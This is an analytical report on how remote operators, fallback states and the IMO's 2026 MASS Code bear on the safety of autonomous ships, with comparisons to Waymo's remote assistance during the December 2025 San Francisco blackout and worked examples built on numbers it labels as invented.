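The Boundaries of Autonomy (BOAUT) project, which ended in 2022, examined what a remote operations centre could contribute to a ship's safety case. It started from the fact that an autonomous ship is designed to leave its planned route when it detects danger. If a sensor error leads the example ship to mistake a patch of waves for a boat, the ship may turn unnecessarily towards shallow water. An operator ashore with a wider picture of the area might see that the turn is a mistake. This role is promising because the operator has some chance of detecting the machine's errors independently.

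University of York's *Boundaries Of AUTonomy (BOAUT)* states that the project "demonstrated and validated" how operators can detect such errors in time, but the summary gives no success rate. It also warns that operators could take unfair blame when automation breaks down, because they have no meaningful influence on the situation. An operator with so little influence cannot guarantee safety. The operator's usefulness also depends on two other problems that the project left for further work: how to contribute a human insight without taking full control of the ship, and how to use reports from untrusted sources, such as members of the public. BOAUT supports having an operator as a second check on the ship's decisions, but it provides no figure that an assessor could use as credit for that check.

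### The example ship's accident rate

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much an operator can add to the example ship's safety. The accident rate is far higher than any regulator would accept, to keep the arithmetic easy to follow.

Suppose that if nobody answered the ship's requests for help, they would lead to 0.4 serious accidents a year, or two every five years. In a quarter of these cases the request comes too late for anyone to prevent the accident. In the rest, the operator fails one time in ten. The share of accidents that still happen is

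0.25 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.325

which gives 0.4 × 0.325 = 0.13 accidents a year. The operator also sometimes overrides software that was working properly, and this causes another 0.02 accidents a year. The total is 0.15.

The operator prevents far more accidents than they cause, so the owner has good reason to employ one. But the operator reduces the accident rate by a factor of only 2.7. An assessor who divided 0.4 by ten because operators succeed nine times in ten would expect 0.04 accidents a year, when the true figure is almost four times as high. Even an operator who never failed and never intervened needlessly could not prevent the 0.1 accidents a year in which the request comes too late.

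The next table halves each cause of accidents in turn and leaves the others alone.

| Change | Accidents a year |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.15 |
| Half as many needless interventions that cause accidents | 0.14 |
| Operator fails one time in 20 | 0.135 |
| Half as many requests come too late | 0.105 |
| Half as many dangerous requests for help | 0.085 |

The most effective change is to reduce the number of emergencies, either by improving the software or by keeping the ship in port in bad conditions. Making requests earlier is the second most effective. Better training or displays would have to halve the operator's failure rate to prevent 0.015 accidents a year, a third as many as earlier requests would prevent.

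Some of these changes are harder than others, and they can affect each other. Earlier requests will include more false alarms, which may lead to more needless interventions. If accidents from needless interventions doubled to 0.04 a year, earlier requests would still reduce the total, to 0.125. Fewer emergencies would also give the operator less practice. If the operator then failed one time in five, halving the emergencies would leave 0.10 accidents a year, still fewer than with any improvement to the operator alone in the table.

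Whether this operator is a guarantor depends on the regulator's limit. With a limit of 0.2 accidents a year, the ship passes only with the operator, who would therefore have to meet all five conditions. An operator who failed three times in ten would bring the total to 0.21, above the limit, so the measured success rate would matter a great deal. If better software halved the emergencies, the ship would just meet the limit with nobody ashore, and the operator would become an extra. With a limit of 0.08, no operator could make the present ship acceptable.

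The calculation counts only emergencies in which the ship alerts the operator. Any accidents that happen because the software fails to detect a danger are additional, and the operator can't be expected to prevent those unless another source of information reveals the danger.

### Emergencies that no designer listed

Critics of this kind of arithmetic reply that it leaves out what people do best, which is coping with the unexpected. A designer can estimate how often the operator will handle listed hazards, such as a late detection or a failed pump, but nobody can estimate how often the operator will cope with something that isn't on the list. Hoem (2022), in *Risk Assessment in the Design phase of Maritime Autonomous Ships*, describes human action as the final and most important barrier against accidents, and considers accurate numerical estimates infeasible while there is so little data on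 how autonomous ships perform.

Asplund and Ulfvengren (2022), in *Engineer-Centred Design Factors and Methodological Approach for Maritime Autonomy Emergency Response Systems*, a paper from the BOAUT project, explain why such emergencies may be the ones that reach the operator. A well-designed ship can at least bring itself to a safe state in every emergency its engineers foresaw. If it cannot, the engineers either overlooked the hazard or misunderstood its full implications. The operator of a very well-designed ship would therefore deal almost entirely with emergencies that the engineers had not listed.

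The objection is right that the calculation undervalues the operator. The calculation may even be too strict about the requests that come "too late for anyone", if that means only that the ship can no longer turn in time. In the Scandinavian channel in 1991, the tanker's captain could not stop the turn but prevented a collision by radioing the ferry. An inventive operator might also prevent accidents in some of the quarter of requests that the designer counted as lost.

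But unlisted emergencies also add accidents. Suppose they would cause another 0.1 accidents a year without an operator ashore, and the operator prevents 60% of them. The ship would then have 0.5 accidents a year without an operator and 0.15 + 0.04 = 0.19 with one. On balance, the operator now prevents 0.31 accidents a year instead of 0.25, but the ship is more dangerous than first calculated. The objection therefore supports keeping an operator more than it supports approving a ship that depends on one.

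The operator is also likely to have the least help in these cases. Asplund and Ulfvengren point out that engineers cannot tailor a display or a procedure to a situation they did not foresee, and the system may then hinder the operator. They add that emergency controls too simple for the ship can leave the operator struggling with both the situation and the system. If the wind were blowing a fire towards the example ship's fuel tanks, the remedy might be to turn the ship, which the operator could not do if the control room had only a stop button. A crew on board could improvise with tools and hoses, but an operator ashore has only the controls and the radio.

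The credit need not stay at zero. The owner could collect evidence from actual voyages by recording every intervention and having independent experts replay each situation in a simulator without the intervention, to see whether the ship would have had an accident, got through unharmed or been safer. The experts would also have to look for emergencies that the operator missed, because a log of interventions does not include them.

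Real cases will be rare, so the owner also needs tests. People who had no part in the design should write the test emergencies and keep them secret from the engineers and the operators. Asplund and Ulfvengren recommend considerable flexibility in such scenarios and less emphasis on realism. That suits these tests, because an operator who thinks of calling a nearby tug should get an answer. The people who write the emergencies may still share the designers' blind spots, so it would help to recruit fishermen, pilots and salvage crews to write some of them.

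An assessor should credit operators with a success rate at the low end of what the test results support. If operators handled 18 out of 20 unannounced test emergencies, their true success rate could still be as low as about 72% at the usual 95% confidence level, so the assessor might allow for 72% rather than the 90% observed. The credit would cover only emergencies that develop about as slowly as those in the tests. A change to the software, the control room or the number of ships per operator would be a reason to test again.

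## Choosing an arrangement that stays safe until a person can help

If an assessor can give the example ship's operator only modest credit for preventing accidents, the owner has two other ways to make the ship safer. One is to involve the operator more, so they already know what is going on when something fails. The other is to give the software a way to keep the ship out of danger until the operator is ready. Either can work. The worrying designs leave the software in control but still rely on the operator to step in at the last moment.

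### The case against sharing control

In *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, Frizell and Weir (2024) argue that designers should either keep the operator in control of a task or trust the machine with all of it. They consider future warships that largely run themselves while a small crew makes the main decisions, and they adapt SAE's levels of driving automation to any task on board. In their version, the operator is in control up to level 2 and monitors the automation at level 3. Levels 4 and 5 need no monitoring, but only level 5 works everywhere. They recommend using levels 0 to 2 or level 5 and avoiding levels 3 and 4 if possible.

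In their scheme, level 5 describes a single task, so a ship with a crew can have some level 5 systems. Such a system may still fail, and the owner must accept that nobody will step in when it does. That is reasonable if the ship can carry on without the system, or if failures are so rare that the benefits outweigh the harm. On the example ship, software that adjusts the engine to save fuel could easily qualify, while collision avoidance would need much stronger evidence. Frizell and Weir add that people would have to judge the system on its overall record, though some of its failures will look like mistakes any alert person would have avoided.

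Their objection to levels 3 and 4 resembles Bainbridge's argument that automation leaves the hardest cases to an operator who is out of practice. They add that failures tend to come with little warning and that the operator may have another main job. They accept level 4 for cars because the software can predict where the motorway ends and can pull the car over if the driver is not ready, whereas battle damage to a warship comes without such warning.

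A designer can also create a level 3 task by accident. Frizell and Weir describe a team in which each operator controls one task. The designer then automates two of the tasks and assigns one person to monitor both. This is harder to spot if the designer defines the task too narrowly. For instance, if the automatic lookout on the example ship is only meant to report radar echoes, it might seem complete even when an operator has to monitor it to decide which echoes matter.

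A backup system can make the operator's position worse. Frizell and Weir call this the problem of humans as the "third line of defence". If the main automation fails and a second automatic system tries to recover but also fails, the operator takes over later, with more damage to deal with and no knowledge of what has happened so far.

Whether the backup is still worth having depends on how often it works. Suppose the example ship's main software fails ten minutes before a collision. An operator with ten minutes to act avoids the collision nine times in ten, but an operator with only two minutes avoids it four times in ten. The table shows the share of failures that end in a collision.

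| Arrangement | Backup works 9 times in 10 | Backup works 8 times in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Operator alone, with ten minutes | 10% | 10% |
| Backup tries for eight minutes, then calls the operator | 6% | 12% |
| Backup starts and calls the operator at the same moment | 1% | 2% |

The numbers are invented, and the last row is optimistic because an emergency that the backup can't handle will probably be harder for the operator too. But a good backup can be worth having even if it delays the operator, and the designer can avoid most of the delay by having the alarm sound as soon as the backup starts.

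### What level 3 really asks of the driver

Frizell and Weir say SAE's level 3 requires the driver to monitor the automation, but the standard lets the driver look away until the car signals for help. Their objection to short notice still holds and may even be stronger, since a driver who has been reading knows less about the traffic than one who has been watching it.

Their other objection, that people are bad at monitoring, applies to level 2, one of the levels they would keep, because SAE requires continual supervision there. They could reply that their level 2 operator is in control of the task and so has more reason to pay attention. That would be true of an operator who orders every change of course on the example ship, but much less so of one who watches the software steer for hours, ready to intervene. A designer who follows their advice therefore has to check what the operator actually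 does.

The correction also matters for level 4. SAE defines a level 4 system as one that needs nobody to reduce the risk while it is driving. A warship system that needs a quick rescue after battle damage would not meet that definition. Frizell and Weir are really warning against a machine that works only under some conditions and cannot stop safely on its own when those conditions end.

### Working alone within limits

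Rødseth and Wennersberg defend a middle option, "constrained autonomy", in which the machine works alone only while it can give the operator more warning than they need to respond. It must therefore alert the operator before it reaches its limits, and operate in a narrower range of conditions than it could technically handle. Handovers can then be planned as part of the voyage, like changes of watch.

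Rødseth and Wennersberg think even 20 minutes' notice, which a sleeping crew might need, may be feasible on the open sea in fair weather with a good long-range radar. At the example ship's speed, this means detecting a ship approaching head-on at 18 knots when it is 11.5 nautical miles away. A drifting boat must be detected at 4.5 nautical miles, but small boats are much harder to pick out on radar, especially among waves. The machine could therefore work alone only where small boats are very unlikely, or where the software can avoid them without help.

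Rødseth and Wennersberg doubt that full autonomy suits ships. Owners are unlikely to leave such expensive property unsupervised, and it is hard to prove that software can handle everything. If an operator is on duty anyway, it usually costs less to leave some difficult situations to them. The problem of proof is a serious objection, but the cost argument is weaker than it looks because an affordable operator may still be too slow.

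The two positions are closer than they seem. Rødseth and Wennersberg doubt full autonomy for a whole ship, while Frizell and Weir recommend it for single tasks. Frizell and Weir also conclude that anyone who may have to take over needs training and enough time to gain situation awareness, which is close to Rødseth and Wennersberg's condition. They differ mainly on whether a machine can reliably warn people that early. In open water it often can, because ships approach slowly and radar detects them early, but a fire or a blackout comes without warning.

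The middle option therefore also needs a fallback state, for when notice is too short or nobody answers. The fallback has to last until someone can help:

time the fallback state lasts > time until help arrives + margin

Help may be an operator who answers in five minutes or a tug that takes three hours, so a fallback that works for one failure may not last long enough for another.

### Fallback states at sea

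A car can often stop at the side of the road and stay there, but a ship that stops its engine drifts with the wind and current. Its designer therefore has to choose among fallback states that each depend on working equipment and a suitable place.

| Fallback state | What the ship needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Engine and steering | In a traffic lane, where faster ships come up from behind, or in strong wind, where a slow ship is hard to steer |
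| Hold position | Thrusters, power and a reliable position | After a blackout, or in wind too strong for the thrusters |
| Anchor | Fairly shallow water, a seabed that holds, and a release that works without main power | In deep water, over cables or pipelines, or in a traffic lane |
| Return to port or a waiting area | Engine, steering, navigation and a clear route | After a blackout or the loss of a reliable position, or when the way back leads through the same fog |

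Slowing down gains more time in some encounters than in others. When the example ship detects a drifting boat one nautical mile ahead, the operator has two and a half minutes at 12 knots and five minutes at 6 knots. With the oncoming ship, the same reduction in speed only increases the time from nine minutes to a little over eleven, because most of the closing speed comes from the other vessel. These figures ignore the time the ship takes to slow down, so the real gains are smaller.

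A ship that stops in a traffic lane may cause problems for other ships, which have to go round it and whose officers may not understand why it has stopped. Under the collision regulations, ships must also avoid anchoring, as far as practicable, in a traffic separation scheme, where ships heading in opposite directions use separate lanes. If the engine still works, it is usually better for the ship to leave the lane at reduced speed and stop outside it.

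A lee shore, a coast towards which the wind is blowing, sets a deadline for any ship that loses power. Suppose the example ship blacks out three nautical miles off such a coast and drifts towards it at 1.5 knots. It has two hours, and the nearest tug needs three. It may be able to anchor once the water is shallow enough, but perhaps only in the last half mile, which leaves 20 minutes to find out whether the anchor holds. The owner can calculate a safer route in advance:

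distance from shore = drift speed × (time until the tug arrives + margin)

With a margin of one hour, the ship should stay at least six miles off. In calm weather, or with the wind blowing off the land, it could safely pass closer.

The failure that triggers a fallback may also disable the equipment the fallback needs. If the example ship loses only its radio link, all four states in the table remain possible. After a blackout, anchoring may be the only one left. If the software has the ship's position wrong, returning to port could run it aground. The designer therefore needs a fallback for each serious failure on each part of the route, and the ship should not sail any part where one of those failures has no fallback.

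### Software that chooses a manoeuvre

A fixed fallback can also be wrong because of what is nearby. Holding position beside a burning boat is a poor choice, and so is continuing slowly past a flag that warns of divers. Ordinary collision-avoidance software works from the positions and movements of objects, so it may not recognise what the flag means.

*Foundation models on the bridge*, from December 2025, tests whether a vision-language model, an AI that interprets both images and text, could choose a safe short manoeuvre while the operator prepares to take over. Separate software first marks the water in a camera image and draws up to 15 short, straight paths that stay clear of obstacles. The model can only pick one of these paths or hold position. The vessel also holds position if the model's answer is late or unusable.

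The researchers used 40 harbour scenes, ten with a divers' flag, ten with a person in the water, ten with a fire and ten with a warning sign. They used AI to add the fires and signs to real photographs. For each scene, at least 11 people judged which options were acceptable and which was best. The table compares the best model's choices, each decided by a majority of three attempts, with two fixed rules.

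| Method | Acceptable choice | One of the best choices |
|---|---|---|
| Vision-language model | 68% | 48% |
| Always hold position | 45% | 38% |
| Always take the path furthest to starboard | 50% | 13% |

The model did better than either rule, but with so few scenes the advantage is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for its 68% runs from 52% to 80%. In about a third of scenes, it chose something that people did not collectively accept. Describing the danger was easier than choosing a path. The fastest of the leading models scored 0.83 out of 1 for its descriptions in under six seconds, while the highest score, 0.87, took 30 seconds or more. Another language model assigned these scores, using descriptions that people had written.

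Most of the worst descriptions involved the divers' flag or a person in the water, which the models missed or mistook for buoys. Some of these answers still recommended sensible actions such as slowing down, so an operator who reads "slow down and keep clear" might reasonably assume that the software has noticed the swimmer. In the ten fire scenes, the chosen path took the vessel an average of 3.5 metres further from the fire after a minute, whereas keeping its course would have taken it an average of 4.3 metres closer. The distances are small because the simulated vessel moved at one knot.

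The team also tried a full handover on a small research ferry, in five runs past a divers' flag. Someone raised the alarm by hand, the model chose a path, and an operator ashore took over with a joystick and brought the ferry to the dock. The joystick gave the operator some control immediately and full control shortly afterwards. If the link failed partway through, the ferry would return to automatic control. The sequence worked, but the model took about 30 seconds to choose. The operators wanted less text, a permanent indication of who was in control, and warnings drawn on the camera picture so they would not have to keep looking at a map.

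This design largely avoids the third-line problem because it alerts the operator before the model starts to choose. Its main weakness is that something else has to notice the danger first. The results are also weak evidence about large ships, since the example ship travels about 185 metres in 30 seconds and cannot follow short, straight paths from a standing start. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may well be faster and more accurate. The owner would still need tests in the dark, in rain and at the ship's normal speed.

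### An empty bridge in the open ocean

The open ocean is a more natural place to try the middle option than a harbour. In June 2026, ABS (2026), a classification society that checks ships against technical standards, announced a study of a "conditional unmanned bridge" with Polaris Shipping, the shipbuilder HD Hyundai Heavy Industries and the navigation company Avikus. The ship is one of Polaris's very large ore carriers, of about 325,000 tonnes. Its crew could leave the bridge empty during deep-sea passages only under defined low-risk conditions.

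Polaris will use records from its own ships, including crew response times, to set the boundary between human and automatic operation. Avikus will specify the navigation system, Hyundai will work out what changes the ship needs, and ABS will review the concept's safety and compare the concept with current rules. The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation* adds that these passages have light traffic and that the technology could reduce working hours.

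These conditions answer much of Frizell and Weir's objection. The crew know roughly when the ship will approach a coast or a shipping lane, so they can return to the bridge well before then. The fallback is also easier because, although the water is too deep for anchoring, a ship hundreds of miles from land can stop and drift for a long time without hitting anything. Engineers are on board to repair the engine if it fails. On the example ship, near a coast and with nobody on board, the same failure could become an emergency within hours.

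Drifting is less safe in heavy seas, and a loaded ore carrier can take miles to stop, so it has to detect a small boat very early. Records of officers already on the bridge would underestimate how long the crew would take to respond from their cabins. Records of captains called from rest would be closer, but a captain called to an unmanned bridge has no colleague on watch to brief them.

The project is so far a concept study and provides no evidence that an empty bridge is safe. The announcement gives no limits for traffic, visibility or waves, and without them "low-risk" could describe a few quiet hours a week or most of an ocean crossing. Avikus expects this to be the first form of autonomous shipping to reach the market under the IMO code. Because Avikus sells the navigation system, a regulator should want to see the data behind the limits.

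### Answering questions without steering

A person can also help a vehicle without taking the controls. Companies call this remote assistance: the vehicle sends a question, a person answers it, and the software continues to drive. In a letter to the US senator Edward Markey, Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, sensibly requires that a truck stay safe even if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the motorway (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*).

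Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, uses remote assistance on a much larger scale. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per assistant, too many for one person to watch, and Waymo does not ask assistants to watch them all. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, an assistant waits in a general pool, answers one car's question and returns to the pool. The questions range from whether the cabin is clean to how to get round an obstacle. The car can reject the answer, and it resolves most questions itself before an answer arrives.

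An answer takes seconds on average, according to the letter, and the car brakes and swerves in emergencies without help. If the link fails, the car is supposed to find a suitable place to pull over. A specially trained team in the United States can also move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but as of February 2026 nobody had done this outside training.

In principle, this is a good arrangement for people who cannot act quickly, but it is hard to check how much the cars depend on it. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says that all seven companies he wrote to refused to disclose how often their assistants intervene. Waymo told Markey that the number of requests is not material to its cars' performance. That may be true in normal conditions, but a regulator needs the number to work out what happens when too few assistants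 are available.

Advice can also cause harm. The senator's report cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car relied on wrong information from an assistant and passed a school bus with its stop sign out. The car's ability to reject bad advice did not prevent this. A car asks for help when it cannot settle something itself, so it may have little to check the answer against. On the example ship, the operator might wrongly tell the software that a fishing boat has no nets in the water. The software could check the route for other vessels, but perhaps not for nets.

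### What happened when many cars asked at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a junction with dark signals as one where everyone must stop and take turns, but they sometimes ask a human assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day but sent requests so quickly that a backlog formed. Some cars stood at junctions while they waited for a reply.

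Waymo's data show 1,593 stoppages in the affected area, according to The Voice of San Francisco. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describes these as stops of at least two minutes. A company spokesperson told The Voice that just over 800 cars had entered the area, so some must have stopped more than once. Reports of more than 1,500 stalled cars probably count stoppages rather than cars.

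*Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's account of a March 2026 hearing, says that at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services. One or more of them delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, which can be fatal for a patient, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo had told the state regulator of a "small number of instances". An emergency dispatcher also spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline. KQED reported that the company counted 62 cars that its roadside staff or tow trucks had to retrieve, and two more that emergency workers moved.

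The accounts of the hearing describe blocked roads, not collisions. Waymo also told Markey that over 127 million miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers in the same areas. A strong record in ordinary traffic does not rule out a bad failure in a power cut, because crash rates do not include delays to ambulances.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith puts more of the blame on how the cars wait. He says a car that simply pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3, and he wants the SAE standard to set a minimum for an acceptable fallback. Both explanations fit the evidence, since more assistants would have shortened the queue and a better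 place to wait would have made it less harmful.

A small shortage of assistants can produce long delays. Suppose all 70 are available and each needs 30 seconds per request, so they answer 140 a minute. If 160 requests arrive each minute, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and a new request takes more than four minutes to reach an assistant. Apart from the number of assistants, these figures are invented. In practice, some cars would resolve their own questions and stop waiting, but stopped cars also block others, which may then need help. Smith noticed pictures of robotaxis blocking one another, and warns that a system that treats each car separately may fail to identify which one to free first.

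An event that leaves a system needing help can also cut it off from the people who could help. *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) reported that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks. Waymo blames the backlog, so lost connections may not have been the main cause, but more assistants would not have helped a car that could not reach them.

Waymo says it has since given its cars information about power cuts, so they can cross dark junctions with less hesitation, and has improved its staffing for major incidents. At the hearing, it would not say how many people it had added. KQED later reported another traffic breakdown involving Waymo on 4 July 2026, which may have had a different cause. Zoox, a competitor, told Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are and will take cars out of service or bring in more staff if necessary. This approach seems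 better because it limits demand before a queue forms.

A control room for ships can have the same problem with far fewer vehicles. If fog makes all three of the operator's ships need help at once and each takes 15 minutes, the third ship's fallback state has to keep it safe for more than half an hour. The owner could call in a second operator when fog is forecast, or keep one ship in port.

### A different arrangement for each part of the voyage

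The owner of the example ship could choose different arrangements for different parts of the voyage, depending on how long the ship can wait for help, as in this invented plan.

| Part of the voyage | Who controls the ship | If nobody answers | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open coastal water, at least six miles off | Software, with 12 minutes' notice to the operator | Slow down, then stop and drift | A small boat that the sensors detect late |
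| Traffic lane | Software, with the operator following closely | Leave the lane slowly and stop outside it | A blackout in the lane |
| Narrow harbour approach | Operator, with no other ships to watch | Nothing that lasts more than a few minutes | Any loss of power, steering or radio link |

In open coastal water, the middle option is reasonable if the software can avoid small boats by itself. The traffic lane is harder, because a blackout removes the planned fallback. The owner might fit a second, independent power source for the steering and a small thruster, or choose a longer route that avoids the lane.

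In the harbour approach, no fallback state stays safe until a person can help, so Frizell and Weir's advice to keep the operator in control makes more sense there. But control from shore depends on the radio link, and even an attentive operator cannot steer a ship that has no power. A tug made fast before the ship enters the channel could hold it if the link or the power failed. If the tug or the operator is not available, the ship should wait at an anchorage outside the harbour, where a delay does little harm.

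## Checking what the law requires of the person in charge

The owner's plan for each part of the voyage still has to be legal. A regulator must check whether the law allows the operator to sit ashore, attend to other ships, or let the software avoid small boats on its own. Some legal duties require a person to act in real time, others require a person to be ready to act later, and a few require only that a named person be responsible.

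### The standing of the MASS Code

The IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted its code for autonomous ships, the MASS Code, in May 2026 as resolution MSC.595(111). The full text is in Annex 16 of the IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). The Committee invited governments to put the code into effect from 1 July 2026, but the code is not mandatory, and nearly all its provisions use the word "should". It binds an owner only if the flag state, the country where the ship is registered, puts it into national law or makes it a condition of approval.

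The code covers cargo ships that fall under chapter I of the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS). Broadly, these are ships of at least 500 gross tons on international voyages. The code does not cover passenger ferries or warships. If the example ship never left one country's waters, the code would not apply to it automatically, but the national regulator might use the code as a model.

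The IMO (2026) expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030 and to bring it into force on 1 January 2032. Several delegations called this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 instead, according to the main part of the IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*. The committee's working group accepted that 2032 was ambitious but kept the 2030 adoption target, which it may revisit.

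In the meantime, governments are supposed to gather evidence from ships operating under the voluntary code, in a trial the IMO calls an experience-building phase. The committee agreed in May to hold the trial, but its working group ran out of time to discuss how it would work. The committee left that to its next session, which the IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026) lists for 14 to 18 December 2026. As of early December, the committee has not decided what data governments will report. It has also postponed a Saudi Arabian proposal to cover interaction between people and automation in the code until the trial. A regulator who approves a ship now could still require the owner to record response times and missed alarms, because the binding rules will depend on whatever evidence exists when they are written.

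### Which duties need a fast response

The code does not sort its duties by speed, but an assessor can.

| Duty under the code | Paragraph | What it demands of the person |
|---|---|---|
| Be responsible for the ship's safe operation at all times | 14.2.1.10 | A named person |
| Approve the voyage plan and any change to it | 16.4.1.1 | A decision before the software uses the plan |
| Have the means to intervene when necessary | 8.7.3 | Readiness, with no stated response time |
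| Receive alerts at all times | 13.3.9 | Readiness |
| Help people in distress | 21.2.2 | Readiness, often for action within minutes or hours |
| Keep an effective watch | 14.3 | Attention in real time |
| Be able to take control during an emergency alarm | 13.4.3 | Action in real time |
| Be able to take over any autonomous function | 8.7.2 | Action in real time, if read literally |

A person can be legally responsible for a ship even when they cannot act in time. The captain of an ordinary ship is responsible for it while asleep, and the code applies the same principle to a master ashore, whether or not that is fair.

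The master should also have the means to intervene (paragraph 8.7.3). The example ship could meet this with a working override, a reliable radio link and a master with the authority to use them. The override should be simple, independent of the system it controls, and able to give control immediately (paragraph 16.5). An owner can comply by fitting a button that works at once, even if the person pressing it needs three minutes to understand the traffic.

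Paragraph 8.7.2 is much harder for the example ship to satisfy. It states that a ship operating without any human interaction has limitations, and that the responsible crew and operators should therefore "always be able and prepared to take over" autonomous functions, without risk to the outcome of the task. Read literally, this is impossible in an encounter like the one with the drifting boat, which can leave the operator too little time. A regulator who read it that way would have to keep the ship out of waters with small boats, or insist that somebody follow it continuously.

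The paragraph can also be read as a rule about dividing work between people and software, and other parts of the code support that reading. Paragraph 4.2 defines an autonomous process as one that determines its actions without human intervention under specified conditions. That definition would mean little if a person had to be able to step in at every moment. The "ample time" that paragraph 8.7.4 recommends for gaining situation awareness implies that operators may start without it. On this reading, the software must keep the ship safe until the operator is ready. This interpretation is more workable, but it gives little weight to the word "always". The IMO should settle the matter before the code becomes binding.

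Regulators can apply a more practical test from paragraph 14.2.2.2. Owners should not assign operators ashore any task that they cannot carry out safely and effectively from the control room. If an owner's safety case relies on the operator to avoid small boats at the last moment, and tests show that operators are usually too late, the assignment conflicts with the code, however well qualified the operators are. The owner would have to give the task to the software or change the route.

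### One master for several ships

Under paragraph 14.2.1.14, only one master should be responsible for a ship at any given time. The code does not limit how many ships one master may command, so it neither expressly allows nor expressly forbids the example ship's operator to be master of all three.

Other provisions make that arrangement difficult. Under paragraph 5.9.4, a control room that operates several ships needs a separate staffing document for each ship and a joint plan for watchkeeping. Every flag state that issued one of the documents must approve the plan, so if the three ships fly three different flags, one reluctant authority could block it. Paragraph 13.4.3 is a more serious obstacle. It provides that in an emergency, dedicated operators, including the master, should be able to take control until it is over. If two ships have emergencies at once, a single master cannot do this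 for both.

The owner could instead appoint an on-call master for each ship and have the shared operator act as the officer on watch, much as an officer does on an ordinary ship while the captain rests. Command could also pass from operator to operator at each change of shift, because paragraph 14.2.1.13 allows several masters in succession. With eight-hour shifts, a five-day voyage would have 14 handovers. Paragraph 14.2.1.15 recommends giving the new master enough time at each handover to gain situation awareness before accepting responsibility.

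A joint group of the IMO's safety, legal and facilitation committees had already discussed the frequency of handovers. Its *Report of the MSC-LEG-FAL Joint Working Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2024) records a view that frequent changes of master could make it harder to fulfil the responsibility, although such changes are common on ferries. The group agreed that a master may delegate some tasks but not the overriding authority over the ship. In 2026 the safety committee saw no need for separate provisions on delegation at this stage, so owners and flag states must decide for themselves which tasks a master can delegate.

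### Why the master must be on board when anyone else is

Paragraph 14.2.1.11 allows the master to be on the ship or in a remote operations centre. But under paragraph 14.2.1.12, if crew or other persons are on board, the master should be physically present for the safety of personnel and operations.

The code gives no further reason for the rule, but the discussions in 2024 help explain it. Some members of the joint group saw difficulties with having the master ashore when people were on board, particularly if the link failed. If a fire broke out on the example ship while the link was down, the two engineers on board would have nobody in command to decide whether to fight it or abandon ship. Some suggested that a person on board with a master's qualifications could take over the master's tasks until the link returned. Others replied that qualifications alone might not be enough. The group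 passed the question to the safety committee, and the code resolves it by having the actual master on board.

This duty requires only that the master be ready to respond, since a master on board may still be asleep when something fails. It keeps someone with authority close enough to deal with an emergency but does not make that person part of the ship's moment-to-moment control.

The rule could also discourage owners from sending engineers to prevent blackouts, which is a useful precaution. An owner who wanted two engineers on the example ship would have to send a master as well, and might decide to send nobody. A flag state could reasonably consider an exception for a maintenance team's short trip in sheltered water, but it would need to know who could order an evacuation if the link failed.

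Taken literally, "persons on board" also includes a harbour pilot, a visiting technician or someone the ship has just rescued. But no owner can put a master on board in the middle of a rescue, so the rule presumably concerns people whose presence the owner has planned. Paragraph 21.2.4 supports this reading. It recommends giving rescued people a way to communicate with the control room, which would be a strange priority if the drafters expected a master to be with them. The owner of the example ship should still get the flag state's answer about pilots before the first port call.

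### Control rooms and operator training

A control room needs a certificate for each ship it operates, with inspections at the start and at regular intervals. Under paragraph 18.2.5, control should never be possible from two places at once, and both the ship and the control room should clearly show where the ship is being controlled from. This addresses the kind of confusion that contributed to the John S. McCain collision. Under paragraph 18.2.2, a failure of the control room should not leave the ship in an unsafe state, so the owner cannot treat the room's power supply as separate from the ship's safety.

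Paragraph 14.4.2 requires operators to be qualified to at least the level set by the international convention on seafarers' training, certification and watchkeeping (STCW). Operators also need training in remote operations, familiarity with each ship they are assigned to, and emergency drills. They meet these requirements before a voyage, and meeting them does not establish how quickly an operator will respond at four in the morning.

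The code has no such test, but a regulator could base one on it. Operators should demonstrate that they can perform their assigned functions, and paragraph 9.12.2 recommends involving them when the owner validates the system in realistic situations. If those functions include taking over within five minutes, the demonstration ought to include doing so late in a shift, with two other ships on the screens.

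Paragraph 14.5.1 allows a flag state to count work in a control room as sea service when operators renew their certificates, which makes it easier to keep experienced staff ashore. However, an operator could keep renewing a certificate while losing ship-handling skills. A flag state that accepts remote experience could also ask for regular simulator exercises or short periods at sea.

### Lost links and fallback states

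The code's provisions on lost connections depend much less on people. Under paragraph 17.2.5, a single failure should not reduce the capacity of the connection. Paragraph 17.2.9 recommends monitoring the connection and, if it fails or deteriorates, putting the ship into a fallback state if necessary. Under paragraph 12.6.3, if a security incident cuts communication, the ship should stay in a suitable fallback state until secure control returns.

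Under paragraph 8.4, the designer must define each fallback state in advance, and it must be possible to test how the ship enters and leaves it. The fallback should avoid harm to people, other ships and the environment, and should not itself create an intolerable risk. A ship may need more than one independent fallback at any time, depending on the risk assessment. Under paragraph 23.2.5, the anchor should work automatically or by remote control in these situations.

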